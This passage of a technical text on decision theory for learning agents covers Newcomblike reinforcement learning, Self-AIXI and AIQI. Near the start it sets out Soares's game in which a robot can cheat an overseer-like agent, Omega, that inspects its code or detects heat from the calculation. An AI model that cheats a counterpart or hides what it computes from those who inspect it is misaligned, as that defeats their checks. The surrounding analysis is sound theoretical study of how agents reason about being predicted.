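Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, devised a game about this on a grid of two cells. A robot called Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1, and a robot called Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. The player's score is the value of the cargo in the left cell after five steps. Omega is programmed to trade but cannot simulate Rob to check that he will keep his side of the bargain, so it inspects the first eight registers of his memory. It drops its cargo only if they hold a short program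 that will obviously drop Rob's cargo and then wait.

A simple hard-coded program wins this game. AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, never wins, no matter how large it is or how often it plays. It controls only the register that holds its next action, while Omega also inspects the registers that hold its code.

Soares also gives a less artificial example. Rob can cheat Omega, but only after a long calculation that heats his processor, and Omega refuses to cooperate if it detects heat. Rob earns 2 if Omega cooperates and 1 if it refuses. AIXItl runs a vast number of programs before every action, so it always runs hot and earns 1.

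Wyeth replies that such situations hardly ever occur. If a doctor would treat a patient only when a brain scan showed a particular pattern, the patient would usually fail too, because people can't rearrange their own neurons. At best she could choose what to think about, and Wyeth suggests giving approximations of AIXI similar control over their computations. If an adversary can use an agent's code without running it, he thinks the remedy is engineering, such as keeping the code secret, and that no general decision theory will help much.

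This seems fair when the adversary cares about the exact contents of a register, but others can often learn an agent's policy just by watching it. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) describe a self-driving car that chooses at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same every day, and the careful days turn out better. The company then makes all its cars careful. Once other drivers learn this, they cut in front of the cars, and journeys take much longer than the experiment suggested. Bell and colleagues cite reports that people already bully timid self-driving cars, and they expect such effects to be common wherever AI systems deal with people or each other.

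### A repeated Newcomb game

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1 million or nothing. It can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already inside. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because agents who do so usually find the million.

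A repeated version with smaller numbers shows what learners do. In each round, the learner takes only the opaque box with probability p. Beforehand, the predictor samples the learner's policy once, as if it ran a copy that tossed its own coin. If the copy takes one box, the predictor puts 10 in the opaque box. Taking both boxes adds 1. The expected rewards are:

- one box: 10p
- both boxes: 10p + 1

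A value learner, such as Q-learning or Sarsa, estimates these two numbers. If p starts at 0.5, it learns that taking one box earns 5 and taking both earns 6, so it takes both more often. When p has fallen to 0.1, taking one box earns 1 and taking both earns 2. The learner earns less and less, but taking both always looks better by 1. It ends up taking both every time and earning 1.

Policy search compares the average return of whole policies:

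p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 1) = 1 + 9p

This is highest at p = 1, so policy search learns to take one box and earns 10.

### The missing part of the gradient

Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE might seem likely to agree with policy search, as they should about the solvent. But the standard estimate multiplies each reward by the relative change in that action's probability when p rises slightly. On average, this gives:

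p × (1/p) × 10p − (1 − p) × (1/(1 − p)) × (10p + 1) = −1

The true derivative of 1 + 9p is +9. The estimate has the wrong sign, so the learner lowers p until it always takes both boxes.

As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, the usual derivation assumes that only the policy depends on the parameters. But in the Newcomb game, raising p also fills the opaque box more often. This adds 10 to the derivative whichever action the learner takes, raising it from −1 to 9.

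Researchers have developed corrections for similar problems in performative learning, where adopting a policy changes the data it receives. For example, applicants may fill in a loan form differently once they know how the bank scores it. *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (2024) splits the gradient into the same two parts, one for the policy itself and one for people's response to it, and estimates the second from data.

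This literature distinguishes a performatively stable policy, which is the best response to the conditions it creates, from a performatively optimal one, which earns the most when each policy is judged under the conditions it creates. In the Newcomb game, taking both boxes is stable, while taking one is optimal. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the optimal policy when the probabilities of moving between states depend on the policy.

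### A predictor that foresees the action

Now suppose the predictor foresees the action itself, including the result of any coin the learner tosses. Taking one box then always earns 10 and taking both always earns 1, so a value learner takes one box. The policy-gradient estimate is 10 − 1 = 9, which is now correct. The average return is 10p + (1 − p) = 1 + 9p, as before, so policy search gives the same result with either predictor.

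| Learner | Predictor samples the policy | Predictor foresees the action |
|---|---|---|
| Value learning | Both boxes, earns 1 | One box, earns 10 |
| Policy gradient | Both boxes, earns 1 | One box, earns 10 |
| Policy search | One box, earns 10 | One box, earns 10 |

Bell and colleagues note that a predictor of actions fits into an ordinary Markov decision process. They consider a predictor of policies more realistic for AI, because someone who has a program's source code may know the probabilities it uses without being able to predict each random choice. A value learner's reward can therefore depend on whether the predictor knows the learner's random seed. When the learner experiments with taking only the opaque box, it finds 10 inside if the predictor knows the seed, but otherwise it usually finds the box empty.

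This may explain why researchers have reached different conclusions about such learners. Some have argued that any reinforcement learner will learn to take one box because that earns the money. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) found that unmodified algorithms reached the choice with the highest expected utility, as we would expect if the predictor's guess follows the action. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) proves that an agent which repeats whatever earned high rewards in similar problems will follow evidential decision theory. But the result depends on whether the agent credits the reward to its policy, as policy search does, or to the action drawn from that policy, as a value learner does.

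A value learner doesn't simply follow causal decision theory either. Both predictors fill the box before the learner chooses, so a causal reasoner would take both boxes with either predictor. The value learner does so only when the predictor samples the policy.

### Which policies a value learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues study Newcomblike decision processes, in which rewards and next states can depend on the agent's policy as well as on its state and action. Their main theorem concerns learners that, in the long run, almost always choose the action with the highest estimated value. If such a learner's policy converges and its estimates become accurate for that policy, then the policy must be ratifiable, which means that every action it selects has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows the policy.

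The theorem holds because, if another action were better under the final policy, the learner would eventually discover this by exploring and change its policy. Q-learning and Sarsa meet the theorem's conditions if they try every action infinitely often, use suitable step sizes, and face an environment that responds only slightly to slight changes in the policy.

Always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy in the Newcomb game. Always taking one box is not ratifiable because taking both would earn 11 at p = 1. A value learner that keeps exploring therefore can't settle on always taking one box, even though that policy earns the most.

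If a learner doesn't keep exploring forever, Bell and colleagues prove only that the actions its policy takes must have equal value, and any policy that always takes the same action satisfies this. Suppose a learner starts with estimates of 10 for taking one box and 0 for taking both, and never explores. It takes one box forever and earns 10 each time, because it never finds out that taking both would have earned 11.

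Every environment that responds smoothly to the policy has at least one ratifiable policy. The earlier supervisor, who intervened only if the robot was certain to polish the part, did not respond smoothly. But a learner may not reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists.

In the Death in Damascus problem, for example, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already picked a city by predicting the traveller's policy. The traveller earns 10 for surviving and 0 for dying. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half, which is also the best policy and earns 5 on average.

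A learner that takes its favourite action except when it occasionally explores at random can't settle on this policy, because it always has a favourite. If it favours Damascus, Death usually goes there, so Aleppo soon looks better and the learner switches. Death predicts the learner's current policy, so switching doesn't help even if the learner spends half its time in each city overall. With a 10% chance of picking the other city, it earns only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 1.8 on average, and this falls towards 0 as it explores less.

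Softmax learners do better here. They choose actions with higher estimates more often, so they can mix two actions with similar estimates. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version in which dying in Aleppo earns 5, where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two times in three. The learners reliably found this policy if the randomness in their choices fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which such a learner almost surely never settles. Its only ratifiable policy mixes the actions equally, and updates near that policy push the learner away from it.

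They suspect the same of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the learner's probabilities, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10. In their simulations, learners with a favourite action kept switching favourites at longer and longer intervals, but they have not proved it.

The share of time an agent spends on each action might settle even if its policy never does. For problems with a single state, Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner becomes nearly deterministic and these shares settle, every action that keeps a positive share must earn the same reward when the agent always takes it. The two cities meet this condition because always going to either one earns 0, but the boxes don't because always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 1.

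### Imperfect and slow predictors

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same payoffs with a less reliable predictor. If the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is α, the predictor predicts one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The average return rises with p only if α is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, always taking one box earns 9 and always taking both earns 2. A value learner would take both at any accuracy, because the extra box always adds 1.

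Aryal and colleagues' agent chose the best policy at every predictor accuracy they tested. It uses infra-Bayesianism, which evaluates a choice by its worst expected result over a set of hypotheses when there is no good basis for assigning them probabilities. But the agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at the start, so it had nothing to learn and faced no such uncertainty. It succeeded because it scored whole policies, and an ordinary planner that did the same would also have succeeded.

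Policy search also has a weakness, which the self-driving cars illustrate. It has to test a new policy long enough for others to respond. Suppose the learner's p is 0.5 and it tries 0.6 for a day, but the predictor still uses 0.5. The return is 10 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 5.4, which is less than the old policy's 5.5, so policy search moves towards taking both boxes. If the predictor had used 0.6, the return would have been 6.4.

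A slow predictor can make the problem easier for a value learner. Suppose the predictor always predicts that the learner will repeat its last choice. Taking one box then gives up 1 unit of reward now and adds 10 in the next round. If the learner includes its last choice in the state, this is an ordinary decision process, and Q-learning learns to take one box if its discount factor is above 0.1. Researchers disagree about whether a learner with a lower discount factor, which takes both boxes, is making a mistake.

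### Copies and overseers

Wyeth suggests that causal reasoners would do well in most of these cases. A predictor usually has to run an agent's program to find out what the agent will do, so the agent can't tell whether it is the real agent or the predictor's copy. Suppose it considers each equally likely. If it is the copy, taking one box puts 10 in the real agent's box, and if it is real, it gives up 1 by taking one box. On average, taking one box is better by 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, as long as the copy cares about the real agent's reward. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) provides a formal setting for such questions, in which parts of the environment follow policies that depend on the agent's policy.

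This argument does not help a value learner, because the learner's table changes only when it receives a reward, and no reward follows the copy's choice inside the predictor.

The outcome can also depend on who assigns the reward. In *Approval-Directed Agency and the Decision Theory of Newcomb-like Problems*, Oesterheld (2019) considers agents that maximise a score from an overseer, and shows that their behaviour follows their own decision theory in some situations and the overseer's in others. For example, suppose the overseer can't look into the opaque box, always assumes a 50% chance that it is full, and gives 5 points for taking one box and 6 for taking both. Agents trained by either value learning or policy search then learn to take both boxes, whatever the predictor does.

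### No best rule

Choosing Q-learning settles what an agent will do in Newcomb's problem, even if the programmer has never heard of the problem. She doesn't specify in the program whether the agent should count its policy's effect on the predictor. The update rule determines this by crediting rewards either to actions or to policies.

Crediting whole policies does not always find the best one. Suppose a learner and a second player each choose A or B, and the second player draws its choice from the learner's policy. The learner earns 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. When the learner chooses A with probability p, A is worth 2p and B is worth 1 − p, so a value learner moves towards A only if p is above one third. The average return is 2p² + (1 − p)², which also rises with p only above one third. A policy search that tries small changes therefore ends at B if it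 starts with p below one third, just as the value learner does, and earns 1 instead of 2. A search over all policies would find A, but few real problems are small enough for that.

Bell and colleagues mention another approach, in which the learner predicts the return as a function of the whole policy. In principle, this avoids the failures they describe, but they say it remains to be seen how practical it is.

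An environment can also single out one kind of agent, as in Orseau and Ring's framework, so no learning rule is best everywhere. For example, Omega could fill the box only for programs that contain a table of action values, and policy search would then earn less than Q-learning. Alexander and colleagues propose to measure an agent's capacity for self-reflection by its average performance across many environments that simulate the agent. The ranking of learning rules then depends on which environments the average includes and how it weights them, much as a Bayesian agent's choices depend on its prior.

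## Agents that predict their own actions: Self-AIXI and its successors

Empirical Sarsa avoids the solvent because its estimates include what the robot actually did after exposure. A universal Bayesian agent can do something similar if it forecasts its own later actions instead of assuming they will be the best ones. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya et al., 2023) defines such an agent, called Self-AIXI.

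Self-AIXI came from an attempt to understand why programs such as MuZero, which learned to play chess and Go, do so well. Protecting agents from damage was not the goal. MuZero searches ahead for a good move and then trains a network to predict the move that the search found, so later searches start from better guesses. AIXI plans from scratch after every percept, without reusing earlier searches. Self-AIXI goes to the other extreme and replaces the search with predictions of its own behaviour.

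### Two mixtures and one maximum

Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture of environments, ξ, which predicts percepts. It adds a mixture of policies, ζ, which predicts its own actions. Each policy π starts with a prior weight, and the agent updates the weights whenever it records an action a after a history h:

new weight of π = old weight of π × π(a | h) / ζ(a | h)

Policies that gave the action a high probability gain weight, just as environments do when they predict a percept well. The agent then combines the two mixtures to calculate values:

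Q(h, a) = Σ(e) ξ(e | h, a) × [r + γ × V(h, a, e)]

V(h) = Σ(a) ζ(a | h) × Q(h, a)

Here r is the reward in percept e, and γ is the discount factor. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q(h, a). AIXI uses the same first line, but its second line is V(h) = max(a) Q(h, a).

For example, suppose the bridge takes the commuter past a bakery. The bridge route takes 30 minutes if she drives straight past and 45 if she stops, and the tunnel takes 35. She always means to drive straight past, but she stops four times in five. If she plans like AIXI, she expects 30 minutes and takes the bridge. If she plans like Self-AIXI, she expects 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 30 = 42 minutes and takes the tunnel. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that the framework may describe human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

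Self-AIXI's two mixtures are both Bayesian, but the way it chooses actions is closer to temporal-difference learning, a family of methods, including Q-learning and Sarsa, that correct earlier estimates with later ones. Like Sarsa, Self-AIXI values each action by assuming it will behave as usual afterwards, and then picks the action with the highest value. But it calculates these values from its two mixtures, so it has no table of values and no step size.

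This single maximum is enough to improve the agent's behaviour over time. Suppose the solvent is harmless and Self-AIXI is given the rewards, but ζ initially assigns equal probability to working and idling at step 2. Self-AIXI then values step 2 at 2.5. At step 2, it compares 5 for working with 0 for idling and works, and ζ is updated on that action. If ζ started with a uniform prior over the probability of working, it predicts work with probability 0.9 after eight trials, and step 2 is valued at 4.5. With more trials, the value approaches 5, which AIXI would have calculated at once.

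Catt and colleagues also compared simplified versions of the two agents in five environments. The self-predicting version did better in three and equally well in the other two.

### The solvent, with a forecast that counts

The following values are derived here from Catt and colleagues' definitions and are not their own result. Suppose the log records movements, the agent plans to the end of each trial, and ξ has learned that working earns 5 and idling earns 0. Suppose also that ζ has learned from the log that the robot idles four times in five after exposure.

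| Agent | Value of step 2 after exposure | Solvent | No solvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | max(5, 0) = 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Self-AIXI | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1 | 2 | 5 |

Self-AIXI leaves the solvent alone because its planner averages over its forecast instead of taking a maximum. The difference from AIXI can't come from ξ, since both agents have the same beliefs about the environment. It can't come from the forecast alone either, since Joint AIXI makes the same forecast and still arrives at 6.

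The prior still matters on the first trial. Let v be the weight on the policy "idle four times in five after exposure", and let "always work" have the rest. The solvent is then worth 6 − 4v. The Bayesian robot started with the same formula, but its weight was on a hypothesis about the solvent rather than about the robot. Self-AIXI tries the solvent if v is below one quarter. The first time it idles, v rises to 1 and the value drops to 2. So the prior over policies determines whether the robot tries the solvent, and the averaging lets it learn from the result.

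An agent's action can also be evidence about its later actions. Suppose Self-AIXI gives equal weight to a diligent policy, which uses the solvent one time in ten and always works, and a lazy policy, which uses it nine times in ten and always idles. If Self-AIXI updates ζ on the action of using the solvent before valuing that action, the lazy policy's weight rises to 0.9 and the action's value is 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. Without the update, its value is 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5.

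Catt and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about which calculation Self-AIXI uses. Wyeth and colleagues point out that one of the paper's equations leaves out the update, which would make Self-AIXI a kind of causal reasoner that looks one step ahead. They think Catt and colleagues probably meant to include the update, which would make it an evidential reasoner.

Self-AIXI still maximizes over its present action, so it assumes it can carry out whatever it selects now. This does no harm in the exposed state, because intending to work is the best it can do there. In the room with crossed wires, it would select "work" but idle, as empirical Sarsa does.

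### Does Self-AIXI become AIXI?

Catt and colleagues' main theorem says that as Self-AIXI gains experience in any environment in its class, the expected difference between its value and AIXI's shrinks to zero, with both values calculated under ξ. The argument has three steps:

1. ζ learns to predict what Self-AIXI does.
2. The best single action is then hardly better than the action ζ predicts, so little is left to gain by changing one action at a time.
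3. If the agent can gain little by changing one action, it can gain little by changing its whole policy.

The first step requires the policy class to contain Self-AIXI itself. Catt and colleagues assume this and leave finding a suitable class to later work. Wyeth and colleagues have since used reflective oracles to construct one.

The third step requires a condition called off-policy sensibility. A policy's shortfall after some history is the best possible value from there minus the value of following the policy. Under this condition, the average shortfall after the worst possible next action is at most 1 + α times the average shortfall after the actions the agent takes, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, the first average can be at most about 11% larger than the second. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition, except in some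 exotic cases.

In July 2025, Wyeth objected that this condition is inscrutable and essentially assumes the conclusion. In his example, which he credits to a researcher writing as Diffractor, an agent on an island wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. The best plan is to jump in and swim.

Suppose staying is worth 5, swimming across is worth 10, and drowning is worth 0. The agent has never been in the water, and ζ gives swimming a probability of 0.4. The agent therefore values jumping at 0.4 × 10 = 4, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum. For the behaviour that ζ predicts, the shortfall is zero after staying and 10 − 4 = 6 after jumping, so the condition fails. To meet it, the agent would already have to know that it would swim.

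AIXI doesn't have this problem. It takes the better of 10 and 0, so it jumps. But it also assumes it will follow its plan when it values the solvent at 6. Wyeth sees a trade-off here, because an agent that plans on this assumption can't also learn that something interferes with its actions.

He tried to replace the condition with a clearer one. His theorem was meant to show that an agent will act almost optimally if it is nearly certain that it will keep choosing the best action one step at a time. He has since marked the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem is true as stated. The agent may undervalue actions it never takes, as the islander does.

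### Adding random exploration

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, avoid the condition by changing the agent. Their paper is mainly about an agent that has no model of the environment, but they also apply their method to Self-AIXI. With a small probability τ, their version of Self-AIXI picks an action at random. Otherwise it picks the action with the highest value, as before.

Suppose the islander faces the same choice every day and τ is 0.1. It jumps at least one day in twenty, even while it rates jumping as the worse choice. Once in the water, it swims 95% of the time and sinks only when a random choice makes it sink. As ζ learns this, the value of jumping rises from 4 towards 9.5, and the agent starts to jump on most days.

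The proof uses the fact that every action always has a probability of at least τ divided by the number of actions, so any short sequence of actions has some chance of occurring. If the agent's predictions about an unusual sequence stayed wrong, its overall prediction error would not vanish, as it has to. The theorem doesn't guarantee fast learning, though, because the chance of a given sequence can be very small. With two actions and τ = 0.1, a particular sequence of five actions might have a probability of only 0.05⁵, or about one in three million.

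Kim and Lee conclude that this version ends up close to optimal in the true environment. It can't become exactly optimal because it never stops exploring. Their inequalities imply that the remaining loss is at most 2τ/(1 − γ), on a scale where returns lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.001, this bound is 0.02. They still assume that the policy class contains the agent, so their proof removes only one of the two assumptions.

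### Why the solvent doesn't contradict the theorems

The theorems showing that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI assume that the actions in the log are the ones the agent chose. A log of movements instead reflects the agent's policy after the damage has altered it. ζ learns to predict this altered policy correctly, but the altered policy doesn't take the best action at each step, so the two agents disagree about the solvent however much they learn.

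After exposure, the best recorded action is worth 5, but the robot's behaviour is worth 1 on average. Kim and Lee's proof requires this difference to shrink to almost zero, but it stays at 4. In Catt and colleagues' version, the robot can bring the difference to zero on the path it takes by never using the solvent again. It then fails the off-policy condition, as the islander does, because the difference would still be 4 after using the solvent.

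If the log records commands, the agent's choices match the recorded actions again, so both agents value the solvent at 2.

Wyeth proposes a test for any theory of embedded agency: an agent should converge to AIXI's behaviour when nothing interferes with its actions and it can learn this. The test does not cover the solvent case, where AIXI's behaviour is not worth copying.

Before acting, the islander and the robot each predict that they will do badly after a certain step. Only the robot is right, but neither can tell without taking the step, unless its prior already contains the answer.

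### One mixture for the agent and its world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself and about the world in separate mixtures. Wyeth's proposal, self-reflective AIXI, uses one mixture over whole histories, as Joint AIXI does. It also uses a reflective oracle and looks only one step ahead.

Wyeth finds that the separation makes little difference if both designs use the same oracle. Each design gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. Self-AIXI can therefore approximately learn that it is part of its world, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is not. He sees the choice between them as essentially one of inductive bias, meaning which patterns the agent favors before it has much data. The choice of planner has a more lasting effect, since no amount of data brings AIXI's 6 down to 2.

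Meulemans and colleagues independently developed a similar approach, published in November 2025. Their embedded Bayesian agents use hypotheses called universes. Each universe describes the agent's own policy, including how it learns, and everything around the agent, which can include other agents and how they learn. The agents choose actions either by planning ahead or by improving on their predicted behaviour, as Self-AIXI does. By the same arithmetic as before, an agent that takes a maximum at each future step values the solvent at 6 when the log records movements, and one that averages over its predicted actions values it at 2. We therefore can't predict how an agent will respond to damage just from knowing that it is embedded in the sense that its prior includes itself.

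Meulemans and colleagues mainly study agents that have to predict one another. Two agents may resemble each other because they come from the same source, as two copies of one AI model do, or because they independently found the same solution to a problem. In either case, an agent that learns about itself also learns something about the other.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. An agent that is 90% sure the other will make the same choice it does expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own would defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other does.

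A prior that favours short programs encourages the first kind of reasoning. If two robots run the same 1,000-bit program, a description of their universe can include the program once and refer back to it, so it can be shorter than a description that has to include two unrelated programs of that length. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

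They also prove that if the agents' priors have a grain of truth, play approaches what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how far the others resemble it. To supply the grain of truth, they construct a reflective universal inductor, a predictor that covers all computable universes and also gives consistent predictions about universes in which agents use the same predictor. It relies on the restricted oracle described earlier.

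### Learning backward and learning forward

Meulemans and colleagues call model-free learning retrospective because it adjusts a policy to do well on past data. They trace it to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, roughly that animals do more of what has worked and less of what has not. Learning this way works well enough while the environment stays the same, but an environment that contains other learners keeps changing. Meulemans and colleagues want agents to adjust their policies to do well in a predicted future instead.

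Suppose that, in the solvent example, a mechanic seals the controller on every hundredth trial, which makes the solvent harmless for that trial. An agent whose hypotheses include this schedule can value the solvent at 6 on those trials and at 2 on the others. A Q-learning robot that records intended actions and has a single entry for the solvent will average over all trials and value it at 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.04, so it won't use the solvent even on the trials when it is harmless.

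But if the robot can also see whether the mechanic has visited, it can store a separate value for each case and use the solvent at the right times. The update rule still uses only past rewards, but the resulting policy can respond to signs of what is coming. The objection is strongest when the learner faces a new kind of change, such as another agent adopting a new strategy.

Meulemans and colleagues make a related criticism of how language models are trained. Developers first train a network to predict text, then usually train it further with model-free reinforcement learning. The second stage starts from the predictor's weights and adjusts them to produce text that earns more reward, without using the network's predictions of what will happen next to plan. Meulemans and colleagues say the predictive model serves as a "mere initialization for the policy".

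This describes how developers train the network, but not what the network represents afterwards. A network trained by a model-free rule might still contain a model of its own future behaviour, either left over from the first stage or learned because it helped earn reward. The convergence theorems can't settle whether it does, because they concern ideal agents with explicit mixtures. Catt and colleagues' experiments can't either, because their agent has a separate self-model by design. MuZero's network predicts its own moves, but its designers train it to do so, and it also has a model of the game. At most, these results show that self-prediction can be useful, which is weak evidence that a network would learn it without being specifically trained to.

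Avoiding the solvent would not be good evidence of a self-model, because Empirical Sarsa and Self-AIXI both arrive at 2. Empirical Sarsa does so by averaging targets of 1 and 6, and its table contains no prediction that the robot will idle. Self-AIXI uses an explicit forecast, which an engineer could read from ζ. Catt and colleagues count this separation as a safety advantage.

A better test would change the rewards without giving the agent new experience of the solvent. If an engineer tells both agents that work now earns 10, Self-AIXI can use its forecast to revalue the solvent immediately at 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, while the value in Empirical Sarsa's table stays at 2. A trained network that gave 3 would have to represent, in some form, how often it works after exposure. Researchers could also look for that forecast in the network's internal activity before it acts, and check whether altering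 the forecast changes what the network does.

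## AIQI: a universal agent without a world model

Self-AIXI predicts what the world will do and what it will do itself, then combines the two predictions to calculate how much reward to expect. An agent could instead predict the reward directly. For example, someone who has used the same two supermarkets for years can predict her bill at each without knowing any prices or planning what to buy, because her past bills reflect both the prices and her habits.

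Kim and Lee's main agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), works this way. Researchers had repeatedly listed a model-free universal agent as an open problem. One earlier method tries out computable policies one by one without a model of the environment, but its proof covers only tasks that restart after a limited number of steps. Kim and Lee published AIQI in August 2026 as the first model-free agent proven to come close to the best possible behaviour in very general environments.

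AIQI is a good test of where an agent's assumptions about itself come from, because it combines features of AIXI and model-free learning. Like AIXI, it has a hypothesis class and a prior, but its hypotheses are about the agent's own return, which is the target of a model-free learner's updates.

### Predicting the return

At each step, AIQI predicts its return over the next H steps:

R = (1 − γ) × (r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …, up to H rewards)

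Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after that, and γ is the discount factor. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the factor 1 − γ keeps the return in the same range. Ignoring rewards after the first H steps lowers the return by at most γ^H, which is less than 0.01 when γ = 0.9 and H = 44. AIQI then rounds the return down to a multiple of 1/M, which leaves only M possible values to predict. If M is 100, for example, a return of 0.237 becomes 0.23.

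To learn from past returns, AIQI has to include them in its history, but it can't calculate a return until the period it covers has ended. Suppose the commuter wants to predict her total driving time over the next five working days. On Wednesday morning, she doesn't yet know the total for the five days that began on Tuesday. She could solve this with five notebooks, one for each weekday. Each contains her whole diary, but five-day totals only for periods that began on that weekday. On Monday morning she opens the Monday notebook, where every earlier total is complete.

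AIQI does the same with N copies of its history, where N is at least H. Each copy includes a return at every Nth step, and the first return comes at a different step in each copy. AIQI always uses the copy in which a return comes next.

For each copy, AIQI has a Bayesian mixture of return-predictors. A return-predictor φ reads the history h and a possible action a, and gives a probability to each possible return z. The mixture's prediction, ψ, is the weighted average of these probabilities. Once AIQI knows the true return, it updates the weights by the same rule that Self-AIXI applies to its policies, so a predictor gains weight only by predicting returns well. It can use past actions and percepts as clues, but it doesn't have to predict them. AIQI then calculates the value of each action:

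Q(h, a) = the sum of z × ψ(z | h, a) over all possible returns z

Like the exploring version of Self-AIXI, AIQI chooses a random action with probability τ and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. In a talk about AIQI, Kim and Lee explain that it needs these random choices for its predictions to become accurate for every action, not just the one with the highest value.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of method Monte Carlo control. The agent waits for the rewards to arrive, so its learning target, unlike Q-learning's, contains no estimate of future rewards.

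### The solvent, with a prior over totals

We can apply Kim and Lee's definitions to the solvent, though they don't discuss damage. Suppose the robot repeats the two-step task, H and N are both 2, and we ignore discounting, rounding and exploration. One copy of the history then includes the total reward for each trial.

Suppose AIQI starts with two return-predictors. Both correctly predict a total of 5 for a trial without the solvent. For a trial with the solvent, one always predicts a total of 6, and the other predicts 1 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2. If the second has weight v, the value of using the solvent is 6 − 4v, so AIQI makes the same decisions as the Bayesian robot. After the first total of 1, the value drops to 2.

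AIQI learns a value of 2 whether the log records commands or movements, because the totals are the same, whereas AIXI got 6 with a log of movements. AIQI needs no hypothesis about controllers or motors. It would learn the same value if the motors worked but the solvent usually ruined whatever the robot was making.

AIQI's predictors can be much more sophisticated than a table of averages. If a mechanic makes the solvent harmless on every hundredth trial, a return-predictor can count the trials and predict 6 at the right times. It could also calculate its predictions by simulating the robot, the solvent and the mechanic. AIQI is model-free in the sense that its definition doesn't require a model of the world, but its predictors can still contain one. If simulating the world is the simplest way to predict returns, a predictor that does so may end up with most of the weight.

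### How close AIQI comes to the best policy

Kim and Lee's main theorem is that, for any ε > 0, a designer can choose AIQI's settings so that its value eventually stays within ε of the best possible value. This holds with probability 1 in every environment in the class if the return-predictors have a grain of truth. The property is called strong asymptotic ε-optimality.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, for example, the theorem allows exploration on at most one step in a thousand. AIQI also has to distinguish at least 1,000 possible returns, look 66 steps ahead and keep 104 separate mixtures. The theorem doesn't limit how long the learning takes.

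The proof has the same outline as the one for Self-AIXI. With a grain of truth, AIQI's action values become accurate, apart from small errors due to rounding and the limited horizon. AIQI can therefore gain little by changing any single action. The last step shows that it can also gain little by changing its whole policy.

Let G be the difference between the best possible value and AIQI's value, and let g be what AIQI could gain by changing only its next action. Kim and Lee show that

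G now ≤ g now + γ × the average G one step later

where the average follows a particular choice of next action. Applying this repeatedly replaces each later G with another g and another, smaller G. After 39 steps with γ = 0.9, the remaining G contributes at most 0.9³⁹, or about 0.016. The rest of the bound consists of one-step gains, which are small because the action values are accurate.

These 39 steps may follow a path that AIQI rarely takes, so its predictions have to be accurate on that path too. Random exploration ensures this, as it did in Kim and Lee's version of Self-AIXI. The proof also requires N to be larger than H, because the path has to fit between a completed return and the next one in the same copy.

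AIXI lacks this kind of optimality. Lattimore and Hutter proved earlier that no deterministic policy achieves it for ε below one quarter. But the AIQI theorem defines optimality relative to the best value still possible after everything that has happened, so harm that AIQI has already done by exploring doesn't count against it.

AIQI is also asymptotically ε-Bayes-optimal. For any prior weights on the environments in the class, AIQI's expected return under the resulting mixture eventually comes within ε of the maximum. AIXI maximises this expected return, but AIQI never calculates the mixture. The result follows from the main theorem, because an agent that does nearly as well as possible in every environment also does so on average. Kim and Lee extend the main theorem to games between several AIQI agents, which end up in an approximate Nash equilibrium.

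### Why the agent has to be in its own hypotheses

To have a grain of truth, AIXI only needs the true environment in its class, because its programs read actions as input. AIQI's class has to contain this return-predictor:

φ*(z | h, a) = the true probability of return z if AIQI takes action a after history h and then carries on as AIQI

This probability depends on AIQI's later actions. Those actions depend on its mixture, which depends on the predictors in the class. The shopper has a similar problem if she uses her predictions to choose a supermarket each week, because her bill for the month then depends partly on what she predicts.

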